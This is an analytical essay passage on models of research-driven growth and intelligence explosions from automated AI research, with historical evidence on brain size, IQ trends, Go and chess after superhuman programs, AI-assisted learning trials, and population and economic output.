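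The same reasoning applies to tools for thought. Suppose Engelbart had doubled every researcher's productivity and then stopped. With λ = 0.75 and β = 1, progress would at first be 1.68 times as fast. As further progress became harder, growth would gradually return to its old rate, leaving technology 1.68 times as high as it would otherwise have been.

But growth can take a very long time to fall back. In one of Jones's examples, a change raises growth from 1% to 2% a year, and half of that increase is gone after about 41 years if β is 1, or about 203 years if β is 0.2. People living through it could therefore mistake a one-off gain for permanently faster growth.

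### When machines do the research

Once AI systems can do all the research, better technology means more researchers. Let *C* be the computing power available for research and *A* be how efficiently the software uses it. Machine labour is then *L* = *C* × *A*. If a new version of the software does the same work with half the computing power, the same computers can run twice as many researchers. Solomonoff and, later, the roboticist Hans Moravec made much the same substitution decades ago in their models of computer speed.

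Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

With *C* fixed, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). As software improves, it falls if λ is below β, stays constant if they are equal, and rises if λ is above β. In the last case, which is equivalent to *r* > 1, growth is hyperbolic and *A* becomes infinite at a finite date. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) also uses the ratio *r*, and borrows the name "software-only singularity" for hyperbolic growth on fixed hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold and cites estimates for AI software that are mostly above it but very uncertain.

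Doubling *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In the table, λ = 0.75 and the first doubling takes twelve months.

| | β = 0.5 (*r* = 1.5) | β = 1 (*r* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.84 times | 1.19 times |
| Fifth doubling | 6 months | 2 years |
| Tenth doubling | 2.5 months | 4.8 years |
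| Twentieth doubling | 2 weeks | 27 years |
| Time until software is about 1,000 times better | 5.2 years | 25 years |
| Time until it is about a million times better | 6.1 years | 164 years |
| Infinite value | After 6.3 years | Never |

When people did the research, the same two values of β meant growth of 6% or 3% a year, neither of which is an explosion. The number of people doesn't double when technology doubles, so technology developed by human researchers grows exponentially whether *r* is 1.5 or 0.75. The absence of an explosion so far is therefore weak evidence about what machine researchers would do. The ratio of technology's growth rate to that of research effort is much more informative, because it is an estimate of *r*.

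The feedback loop still matters when *r* is below 1. In the right-hand column, software improves roughly as the fourth power of time, while a fixed number of human researchers facing the same difficulty would improve it linearly. The reaction in Yudkowsky's reactor dies out when *k* is below 1, but here the gains last, so progress slows without stopping.

Bostrom's ratio is the special case in which λ is 1 and the system does all the research. His three rows of falling, constant and rising recalcitrance then correspond to β = 0, 1 and 2.

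If computing power grows steadily and *r* is below 1, the growth rate of software settles at λ/(β − λ) times that of computing power. With λ = 0.75 and β = 1, software improves by 15% a year when computing power grows by 5% a year. If human researchers did the work instead and their numbers grew by 5% a year, software would improve by 3.75% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers a wider loop, in which an economy reinvests its output in more machine workers. Labour then accumulates like any other capital, and the standard research-based growth models predict growth faster than exponential.

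### The human share

People with tools fall between people working alone and machines working alone, since their tools speed up only part of the work. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit on the overall speedup. Let *s* be the human share, the fraction of research time that goes to work only people can do. If tools make the rest *k* times as fast, a job that took one hour now takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k* hours. However large *k* gets, the job can't take less than *s* hours, so tools can make research at most 1/*s* times as fast.

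| Human share | Tools 10 times as fast | Tools 100 times as fast | Tools 1,000 times as fast | Limit (1/*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Jones (2026) gives an everyday example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but the owner still has to decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test.

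In the growth equation, the speed-up from tools multiplies *L*. This is a reconstruction of the argument, since Chollet, Engelbart and Yudkowsky did not state their positions this way. As tools improve, the multiple approaches its upper limit of 1/*s*, so people with tools get a one-off gain, as they would from better education. With a human share of 20%, technology eventually reaches 5^*r* times what it would be without tools, which is 3.3 times if *r* is 0.75 and 11 times if *r* is 1.5, but its growth rate returns to *r* × *n*.

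The result changes if the human share keeps falling. Suppose people hand half of their remaining work to tools every decade. The limit 1/*s* then doubles every decade, which has the same effect as increasing the research workforce by an extra 7% a year. Technology can then grow exponentially even if the number of people never changes, which is close to what Engelbart hoped for. But a human share that starts at 20% would fall to 0.02% after a century, or about 23 minutes of a 2,000-hour working year, and it would then be hard to argue that people were still doing the thinking.

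If better technology itself reduces the human share, so that *s* halves whenever *A* doubles, effective research labour rises in proportion to *A*, just as it does in the equation for machine researchers. A person with tools therefore differs only in degree from a machine that replaces the person, and what matters is whether *s* stops falling at some level above zero.

### How strict the limit is

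Amdahl's law assumes that the unimproved work takes as long as before. Research may be more or less flexible than that. Jones modeled a case in which machines take over a fraction α of research tasks and plentiful output from those tasks can make up for scarce human work. With λ = 1, the growth rate becomes *n*/(β − α), and growth explodes once α reaches β. If β were two-thirds, automating two-thirds of research tasks would be enough to cause the explosion.

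He then points out that microscopes, computers, DNA sequencers and the internet have been automating research for a century or more, yet US growth has not risen. He admits that growth might have fallen without them, but concludes that this version is incomplete.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume instead that tasks are "weak links", so that a shortage of one holds back all the others. Their analysis is the closest published work to the human-share argument. They ask how much an economy would gain if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. The gain is (1/*s*)^(σ/(1−σ)), where *s* is now the share of total costs that goes to the other tasks and σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

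| Share of costs that machines do not improve | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 times | 5 times | 125 times |
| 5% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |
| 1% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

The middle column has the same values as Amdahl's law. At σ = 1 the gain is infinite. For the US economy, Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3 and calculate that infinitely productive machines for a third of the economy, roughly half of all paid labour, would raise output by less than a fifth. The true gain would probably be bigger, because people freed from those tasks could help with the rest. Research could also have a different σ from the whole economy. So 1/*s* is a reasonable central case, but the gain depends heavily on how well one kind of work can replace another.

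Their results also suggest that the human share has been falling for a long time. They estimate that if American businesses had kept improving the machines they used in 1950 but had never given machines any new tasks, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimate is rough because their record of which tasks machines took over came from querying ChatGPT, and it drops to 57% with a σ of 0.1. Still, it supports the idea that progress came mostly from using tools for more of the work, and much less from making the same tools faster.

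They also consider a case in which people must always do 5% of tasks. Output rises a great deal as machines take over the other 95%, and growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%.

### The positions as values

| Position | Human share | Returns ratio | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Matters little, since machines would meet the same friction as people | Below 1 | Roughly as steady as before |
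| Vinding and Naam | Falls, but factories, energy and experiments still hold the work back | Could be above 1 | Continued growth without an explosion |
| Engelbart | Keeps falling as people redesign their tools and methods | Not part of his argument | Accelerating, with people still in charge of the thinking |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's weaker claim | Close to zero | Can be below 1 | A century of progress in under a decade, because machine labour grows so fast |
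| Good and Yudkowsky | Zero | Above 1 for many doublings | An explosion |

These values are also reconstructions, and Vinding's position fits least well. His bottlenecks are mostly mines, power plants and instruments, so *s* has to include everything that thinking machines don't speed up, whether or not a person does it, but this doesn't change the arithmetic.

The table also shows that Chollet is right if either of two conditions holds. If *r* is below 1, machine research slows down even when no people are involved. If *s* stays above zero, the process eventually falls back to the pace of its slowest part, no matter how high *r* is. Anyone who predicts runaway growth has to argue that neither condition holds.

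### Generation time

Jones's equation has a further simplification, which is that every improvement goes straight back into research. In practice, someone has to train the next model or build the next chip first. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worked out how much this delay matters in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026. (Ord uses *r* for the whole exponent on *A*, 1 + λ − β, instead of the ratio λ/β. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, his *r* is 1.25 and the returns ratio is 1.5. Both pass 1 at the same point, so the threshold is the same.)

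He first shows that growth can be faster than exponential without a vertical asymptote, which is a date at which the curve goes to infinity. In Jones's equation with *r* above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last, so the times add up to a finite total. Ord's counterexample is d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log *A*. Here the growth rate rises by the same amount with each doubling, so the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …. These times approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so *A* never becomes infinite.

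This could happen if the number of AI researchers were proportional to *A* and each contributed slightly more as the group grew. Ord admits that this case is narrow, and that a little crowding or a slight rise in difficulty would prevent it.

Growth of this kind becomes far more likely once the model includes the delay. Ord divides progress into separate trips round the loop and calls the length of each trip the generation time. If every trip takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve a year. Each one adds a finite amount, so *A* is finite at every date, though it can still grow very fast. A rate of improvement proportional to *A*² produces an asymptote in a smooth model, but an exponential of an exponential when the steps have a fixed length.

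An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many trips in a finite time, so the generation time has to approach zero quickly enough to keep the total finite. Trips of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on take two years in total, while trips of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on add up without limit. The gain per trip hardly matters, as long as the total gain has no upper limit.

Ord illustrates this by comparing two systems. The first multiplies its ability by 2^*A* on every trip, and its generation time falls as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of the trip. The second adds only 1/*n* to its ability on each trip, but its generation time falls slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01. Only the second system's ability reaches infinity at a finite date. But if the first trip takes a year, that date is about a century away, and the first system would be vastly more capable for most of that century. Whether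 a growth curve has an asymptote is therefore a poor guide to how dramatic the growth would be to live through.

Generation time also differs from doubling time. If each generation takes a year but improves on the last by ever larger factors, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at a year, and there is no asymptote.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the main training run of an AI model takes months. An AI system can revise its scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools, in seconds, but Ord expects gains from scaffolding to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

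In Solomonoff's thought experiment, each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the tenth takes a day and a half and the twentieth about two minutes. But if each doubling is one trip round the loop, and no trip can take less than a month, only the first five doublings are unaffected. They take just under four years in total. After that, computing speed doubles every month, so it rises 4,096-fold in the next year but never becomes infinite.

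Ord finds a similar sequence plausible for AI. Growth would start out exponential, at the pace of human research, then become faster than exponential as automation shortened the generation time. Once the generation time could fall no further, growth would be exponential again, but at a much higher rate. It would then level off as AI approached some limit.

The delay also matters in the worked example with *r* = 1.5. Its ninth doubling takes three months, and Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can already take that long or longer. Unless training became faster or developers improved models without retraining them, the smooth equation would begin to overstate progress at about that point, when the software would be several hundred times more efficient than at the start.

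Ord also points out that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an asymptote, because whether growth has one depends on the whole future course of the process. An *r* above 1 today is evidence that growth is accelerating, but the acceleration lasts only as long as *r* stays above 1. He suggests that AI companies report their generation times.

### What the equation leaves out

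The equation's most serious omission is intelligence. In Jones's work, *A* is the productivity of an economy, while for machine researchers it is the efficiency of software. Neither measures intelligence. Ord accepts that the machine version describes a "labour explosion", in which the same computers do more and more work of the same quality. He treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would if that helped more.

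Chan and colleagues would like *A* to cover both efficiency and capability, but say it's unclear how to weigh one against the other. If software needs less compute to run, the same computers can run proportionally more researchers. If it becomes more capable, one has to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable. The error could go in either direction. For example, a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, in which case the equation understates the effect of gains in capability.

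Hutter makes a related distinction between a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of minds inside a computer. If faster hardware speeds up the minds and their world equally, the minds notice no change. An outside observer sees events accelerate until they become incomprehensible, but nobody inside has become more intelligent.

The numbers in the equation can also differ between people and machines. A value of β for crop yields or transistors describes how hard those things are to improve, and the value for AI software could be much higher or lower. The machine version includes computing power only for running AI researchers, although they also need it for experiments, and it omits training data.

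Nothing in the equation makes *A* level off. Jones points out that if there is a best possible idea, explosive research would reach it in a finite time and stop. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested such models on growth of a few per cent a year. Growth in an explosion would be far faster, and problems that researchers must solve in sequence could then matter much more.

The equation also gives exact dates from inexact inputs. In the worked example, raising β from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the value become infinite after about 10 years instead of 6.3. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds randomness because the equation without it doesn't show how uncertain the date is, or how early an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth.

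## What tools have done to human ability and output so far

History can provide one of the numbers needed for the growth equation, namely how fast technology grew compared with the effort people put into it. It also offers a way to test Chollet's claim that civilisation improves itself at a roughly linear pace. That claim covers quantities that have behaved very differently, from the size of the human brain to the number of transistors on a chip, so each has to be examined separately.

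### Brain size

Skulls are the most direct record of prehistoric brains. *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) gives an average volume of 1,458 cubic centimetres for 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from the Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago. Its average for recent people is 1,304, or 11% less. An older survey of 122 populations found 1,349, or 7% less than the Pleistocene average. Nineteen studies over about 90 years have reported a decrease, by 8.5% on average.

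The anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021 that human brains shrank within the past 3,000 to 5,000 years. They suggested that people in large societies could rely on what others knew, so natural selection no longer favoured an organ that uses so much energy. They compared this to ants, whose brains have grown in some species and shrunk in others as their societies became more complex. If they are right, stored knowledge has replaced some of what the brain did, as well as extending what it can do.

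In *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction…* (2022), Villmoare and Grabowski found no shrinkage in the same data. Of the 987 skulls in the 2021 analysis, 578 fell into the most recent hundred-year category, and only 23 came from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. When Villmoare and Grabowski used an average for each century instead of individual skulls, they found no trend over the last 30,000 or 300,000 years. DeSilva's team replied that this gives a century with one skull the same weight as a century with hundreds, which can hide a real change. A simple comparison of Pleistocene skulls with later ones still shows a clear drop.

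The drop is probably real, since many separate samples show it, but 23 skulls from several continents are too few to date or explain it. Either way, brains did not grow. Mental ability may still have changed, because brain size is a poor guide to ability within a species. Einstein's brain, for example, was slightly smaller than average, at about 1,291 cubic centimetres.

### IQ scores

IQ tests go back only about a century, but they measure ability more directly. Average scores rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect. In *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues (2025) put the gain at about three points a decade, with three to four points for reasoning about unfamiliar problems and two for acquired knowledge. Taken literally, a gain of 30 points over a century means that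 the average person of a hundred years ago would score about 70 today, which is hard to believe because 70 is near the usual threshold for intellectual disability.

Gains in intelligence test scores have apparently been weaker since the 1980s, and in some countries scores have fallen. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites reviews that found declines in seven European countries and in 13 countries worldwide.

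Norway has some of the best data, because its armed forces have given young men the same test since 1954. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg, 2019) describes an analysis of men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose up to the men born in 1975 and fell for those born later. Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found the same rise and fall between brothers. Younger brothers do not systematically inherit worse genes than older ones, so the cause must lie in the environment. Some researchers had blamed such declines on less intelligent parents having more children, but that would produce a difference between families rather than between brothers.

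In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) asked whether general ability had changed, meaning whatever makes people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. The Norwegian test covers figure puzzles, similarities between words, and mathematical reasoning. The rise in scores until 1993 came mostly from the figure puzzles, while the later decline came mostly from the word and mathematics sections. Nordmo and colleagues conclude that neither trend reflects a change in general ability. Oberleiter and colleagues use the analogy of a decathlete who trains for a single event. The athlete's total score may rise for a while because of this specialisation, without any improvement in overall athletic ability.

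Tools may have contributed to the decline. The review *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports one team's explanation that young Norwegians now rely on digital devices for calculation and that some of the test's vocabulary is out of date. The point about devices fits Hutchins's remark that the skills a tool replaces may weaken, but it is an interpretation of a trend, and nobody has tested it by taking the devices away.

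The most recent figures show both gains and losses in test scores. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, an abstract for a meta-analysis, covers more than 3,000 changes in scores among over two million people between 1909 and 2025. Depending on the ability tested, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.11 points a year to a gain of 0.30. The researchers add that tests from different decades often don't measure quite the same thing, which limits what the comparison can show. Among people over 50 in 22 countries, scores mostly rose between 2005 and 2022.

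People therefore got better at some mental tasks during the twentieth century, probably without a matching rise in general intelligence. Their scores rose linearly, by three points a decade, but the scale ranks people and has no zero, so a linear rise in scores does not necessarily mean a linear rise in ability. The scores show nothing like the growth of technology over the same period.

### Go and chess after superhuman programs

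Population averages mix the effects of tools with those of schooling, nutrition and much else. Board games allow a cleaner test. Professionals study with computers but have to play without them, so their games show how a tool has affected unaided skill.

In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a later superhuman program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The study compared the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017.

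Memorising the program's moves cannot explain all of the players' improvement. Shin and colleagues found that the roughly 60% of human moves that differed from the program's choice had also improved. So had moves 21 to 50, and by that stage nearly every game has reached a position that no earlier game in the records reached by the same moves. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's line.

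The players also became better at playing new moves. Before the programs, a move that took a game in a new direction scored 0.61 points lower on the researchers' quality index than a familiar move. Afterwards, the gap was 0.09 points.

This timing alone doesn't prove that the programs were responsible, but a natural experiment supports that explanation. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study in which Korean players who were doing military service and had no access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The paper also cites a study in which the average quality of moves rose by about two percentage points in under two years and then levelled off, with young players gaining the most.

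The gain is also small compared with the machines' lead over humans. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has passed an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. That difference corresponds to odds of over 1,600 to one in AlphaGo Zero's favor.

In chess, the improvement came more slowly. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million moves from games by the top 20 players of each year from 1985 to 2021, along with the top 20 juniors and seniors. The best players' accuracy began to rise in the mid to late 1990s, when strong programs ran on home computers and the internet spread records of games. It levelled off in the early 2010s. Programs based on neural networks arrived a few years later and made no measurable difference to the best players' accuracy, though Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, said they had changed his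 style.

Chess players' accuracy correlated with the strength of the best available program (a correlation of 0.75), but two things that both improve over several decades will usually correlate. A better comparison comes from the 1980s, when West German players, who could buy chess computers, improved more than Soviet players, who mostly could not.

A tool can thus improve people's abilities even after they stop using it, as Krakauer said of the abacus. In both games, though, the programs kept getting stronger after the players had stopped improving. If tools for thought produced compounding gains in unaided ability, each better program would have improved the players further.

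### Learning with AI

Professionals who analyse their own games with a program are highly motivated and have to play without it, whereas most people use AI to get something done. Experiments on this kind of use have multiplied since 2025, and many end by testing participants without the AI.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without the language model GPT-4. Those with unrestricted access did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in the exam, which they took without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that the trial's tutoring version, which guided students in working out the answer, largely prevented this harm.

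Even brief use of AI can make people do worse without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu and colleagues gave 354 adults 15 fraction problems. About half could ask GPT-5 for help with the first 12. Everyone did the last three alone, and the AI group did worse on them and gave up more readily. Both groups saw the correct solution after each mistake, but the AI group presumably made fewer mistakes to learn from while it had help.

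Other results show neither a clear loss nor a clear gain in unassisted ability. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that board game players with AI help finished with an average of 27.3 discs out of 64, compared with 21.5 for players without it. Once the help was removed, the players who had received it had no reliable advantage. Those who did best with the AI tended to do worst without it, perhaps because weaker players followed its advice more closely.

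Some of the evidence is hard to interpret because people chose for themselves whether to use the tool. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, while people who had not asked solved 3.86. But people who find puzzles difficult are more likely to ask for help, so the raw difference of 11% is weak evidence of how the help affected them.

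*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found only 20 studies that could establish cause and effect. Students did better while they had AI, but results were mixed when they had to work without it. Tools that gave step-by-step reasoning looked more promising than tools that gave answers. By AI Hub for Education's November update, the number of causal studies had grown to 52. The economist David Deming, who began the year as a sceptic, reported "some cause for optimism" in *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026) after reading more than 75 studies.

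These experiments mostly last between a few minutes and a school term, so they can't show whether years of relying on AI would permanently erode a skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* gives the same caution. Older research on calculators, which found that pupils' skills held up, is a reason not to assume that it would. The trials do show that people's ability with a tool can improve greatly while their ability without it stays the same or declines. This may not matter much for the growth of technology as long as people keep the tool, but it does matter if the tool can't do the part of the work that requires their own judgment.

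### Brains and culture

Over a much longer period, tools and knowledge may have changed the brain. The brains of human ancestors more than tripled in size over the last few million years. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) uses mathematical models and simulations to examine whether culture could have driven this growth.

In their model, a larger brain uses more energy but holds more knowledge, which helps an individual survive. Individuals can work things out for themselves or learn from others. If a group already knows a lot, learning from others is worthwhile, which favours larger brains that can hold and pass on still more knowledge. This process stabilises under most conditions, but under a narrow range of conditions, including very accurate copying between individuals, brains and culture drive each other's growth and take off.

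This would be a case of tools improving the minds that make them, but the growth was extremely slow. If a generation is 25 years, a tripling over three million years is growth of about 0.001 per cent per generation. The growth also stopped, and *Human brains have shrunk* reports no upward or downward trend in *Homo sapiens* brains over the almost 300,000 years that our species lived in the Pleistocene. Culture kept accumulating without further increases in brain size.

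Stone tools give a rough picture of how culture grew. In a 2024 study of the last 3.3 million years, the archaeologists Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the distinct steps that each way of making a tool required. Until about 1.8 million years ago, toolmakers used no more than six steps, which is within the range of apes or untrained people. For the next 1.2 million years, they used four to seven steps. After about 600,000 years ago, they used five to 18.

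Paige and Perreault take this as the point when people began to build on techniques that no individual could have invented alone. The record is too coarse to distinguish linear from exponential growth, and it omits wood, hide and fibre, which have mostly rotted away. But it rules out steady exponential growth from the beginning, because so little changed for well over two million years.

Written records show faster growth. Magnus Enquist and colleagues pointed out in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?* (2008) that counts of poems, musical works and scientific discoveries have often grown exponentially. They asked what has to be true for this to happen. The central idea fits in one equation:

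d*x*/d*t* = *c* + *bx* − *lx*

Here *x* is the amount of culture, *c* is what people would invent with no culture to draw on, *b* is how much new culture each existing piece inspires per year, and *l* is the fraction that people forget or lose.

Suppose people produce 100 new items a year regardless of what they already know, so that *b* is zero, and lose 1% of the stock each year. Culture then levels off at 10,000 items, where losses also reach 100 a year. More accurate copying lowers the loss rate, *l*, and raises the ceiling, but cannot produce exponential growth. Now suppose every hundred existing items also inspire three new ones a year. The stock gains 3% a year from inspiration and loses 1%, so culture grows at close to 2% a year without limit. Enquist and colleagues conclude that exponential growth requires culture to make people more creative.

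This is the best theoretical case for compounding tools for thought, since it needs no change in the brain. However, it assumes a fixed population. If the population grows by 1% a year and everyone writes as many poems as their grandparents did, the yearly output of poems also grows by 1%, even if nobody takes inspiration from an earlier poem. Any test of whether culture makes people more inventive therefore has to adjust for population size. Counting works also gives a minor verse the same weight as the *Iliad*.

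### Population and the speed of progress

The economist Michael Kremer made the number of people central in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, and an idea can serve everyone once somebody has had it. Kremer combined this with the observation that, for most of history, better technology fed more people instead of making each person richer. If technology grows at a rate proportional to population, and population keeps up with technology, then:

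d*L*/d*t* = *c* × *L*²

*L* is the number of people and *c* is a constant. This is hyperbolic growth, because the percentage growth rate, *cL*, rises with the population. Better technology led to more people, who produced better technology. Growth with machine researchers would work the same way, with copies of a program in place of children.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back to one million BC. He found that the annual population growth rate rose almost in proportion to population, by about half a percentage point for every extra billion people. He also used a natural experiment, in which rising seas cut several regions off from one another when the ice sheets melted. By 1500, the larger regions had the more advanced technology. Eurasia and Africa ranked first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out.

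That is a single ranking of five places, which also differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd later compared fishing tools across ten societies in Oceania and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Studies of hunter-gatherers elsewhere have found that the riskiness of the environment predicts toolkits better than population size does.

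The long series also has problems. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued in 2020 that estimates for the distant past are too unreliable to distinguish smooth hyperbolic growth from a few separate jumps, such as farming and industry, with slower exponential growth in between. The same year, David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model that included random shocks to data on world output. Based on earlier history, the model underestimated growth during the Industrial Revolution and overestimated it in recent decades. The exact curve is uncertain, but it is fairly safe to say that growth was much faster in 1900 than in 1500, and much faster in 1500 than in 10,000 BC.

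The loop then broke, because technology kept improving but no longer made the population grow faster. If Kremer's relationship had continued from 1960, when there were three billion people, the population would have become infinite in the early 2020s. Instead, population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, while his relationship would give more than 4% for today's eight billion people. Kremer's full model allows for this slowdown, because in it people have fewer children once they become rich enough.

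### World output since 1960

World economic growth has slowed too. It averaged more than 5% a year in the 1960s and about 3% in the 2010s, and was a little under 3% in 2023 and 2024. Between the 1960s and the 2010s, population growth fell from about 2% a year to 1.2%, which accounts for over a third of the slowdown. Growth in output per person fell from over 3% a year to under 2%.

For most of economic history, growth sped up as the economy got larger, but it has not done so for the past 60 years. The economy has doubled about three times since 1960. Over earlier stretches of three doublings, such as the one from about 600 BC to 1715, growth was faster at the end than at the beginning.

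Slower exponential growth is still far from linear. An economy that has grown eightfold and now grows by 3% a year adds nearly five times as much annually as it did when it was growing by 5%. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, a reply to Chollet, the entrepreneur Flo Crivello points to GDP per person, which has grown enormously over the past 500 years, especially since the Industrial Revolution. GDP per person is a better measure here than total GDP because a larger population does not automatically raise it. It measures aided ability in a broad sense, and by that measure Chollet's description of civilisation as linear is wrong, though he could reply that GDP measures what people produce and not how well they solve problems.

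### What each doubling costs

Chollet's better argument is that science needs ever more resources to keep up its pace. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers to estimate the number of researchers, and compared this number with the rate of progress.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity for computer chips that Thorstad cites. Chip density still doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only about four times. Density therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort, a returns ratio (*r*) of about 5.

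In the American economy as a whole, by contrast, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity has grown no faster. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply a returns ratio of about a third, so research effort has to double about three times for productivity to double once.

The two figures fall on opposite sides of 1, the threshold for an explosion with machine researchers. The chip figure is not a forecast, because chip companies also benefited from advances in physics, optics and software that their own research budgets did not pay for, which makes their returns look better than they were. Transistor counts also measure what the industry set out to increase, while productivity measures what buyers got from it, along with everything that chips don't improve. The comparison does show that returns to research can differ greatly even when ideas are getting harder to find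 in both cases, so an estimate for AI research has to come from AI research itself.

Transistor counts have kept doubling about every two years, but computing progress shows some signs of slowing. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's B200 had 208 billion in 2024. However, the B200 consists of two large pieces of silicon joined together, so part of the increase comes from using more silicon rather than fitting more transistors into the same area. By the early 2020s, the fastest supercomputers were about a tenth as fast as they would have been on their 1993–2013 trend.

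### More people or abler people

No single growth law covers this history:

| Measure | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size | Last 20,000 years | Flat, or down by about a tenth |
| IQ scores | 1909–2025 | Up by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, then mixed |
| Quality of professional Go | 1950–2021 | Flat for 66 years, then a jump |
| Steps in making stone tools | Last 3.3 million years | Nearly flat until about 600,000 years ago, then rising |
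| World population | 10,000 BC to today | Faster than exponential until the 1960s, slowing since |
| World output | 10,000 BC to 2024 | Faster than exponential until the 1960s, then exponential at a falling rate |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2024 | Exponential, doubling every two years |

Only the measures of unaided ability stayed flat or rose modestly. Output can grow because there are more people or because each person produces more, and we can roughly estimate how much each contributed. The last column shows the share of output doublings that came from population doublings.

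| Period | Population | Output per person | Share from more people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 BC to 1500 | At least 100 times | 1.5 times | Over 90% |
| 1500 to 1950 | Over 5 times | 4 to 12 times | 40–55% |
| 1950 to 2020 | 3 times | About 4 times | About 45% |

The early income estimates are little better than guesses, and the wide range in the middle row comes from disagreement over how to value goods that did not exist in 1500. The change around the Industrial Revolution is too large for these problems to explain.

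More people also help find the ideas that make everyone richer, so the last column understates their contribution. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones breaks down the growth in American income per person since the 1950s, which was about 2% a year. He attributes about half of it to having more researchers, with 0.7 percentage points from a growing share of people working in research and 0.3 from population growth. Another 0.5 came from education, and the rest came from more people having jobs and fewer barriers keeping talented people out of the jobs that suited them.

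Education is the only item on the list that clearly makes people more capable, and much of what it teaches is how to use existing knowledge and tools. Neither education levels nor the share of people in research can rise forever. In Jones's calculation, once both have levelled off, only the 0.3% from population growth remains. In a growing number of countries, the population has already started to shrink.

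## Whether people are the part that limits progress

If Jones is right that half of the growth in American incomes came from having more researchers, then research was short of people. This is hard to reconcile with Chollet's view that human brains were never a significant bottleneck, but it doesn't settle why research needed more people. It may have needed more hours of ordinary thinking, which a bigger population or a faster machine could supply. It may also have needed thoughts too complicated for any human brain, and adding people would not have helped with those.

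### Limits that tools leave in place

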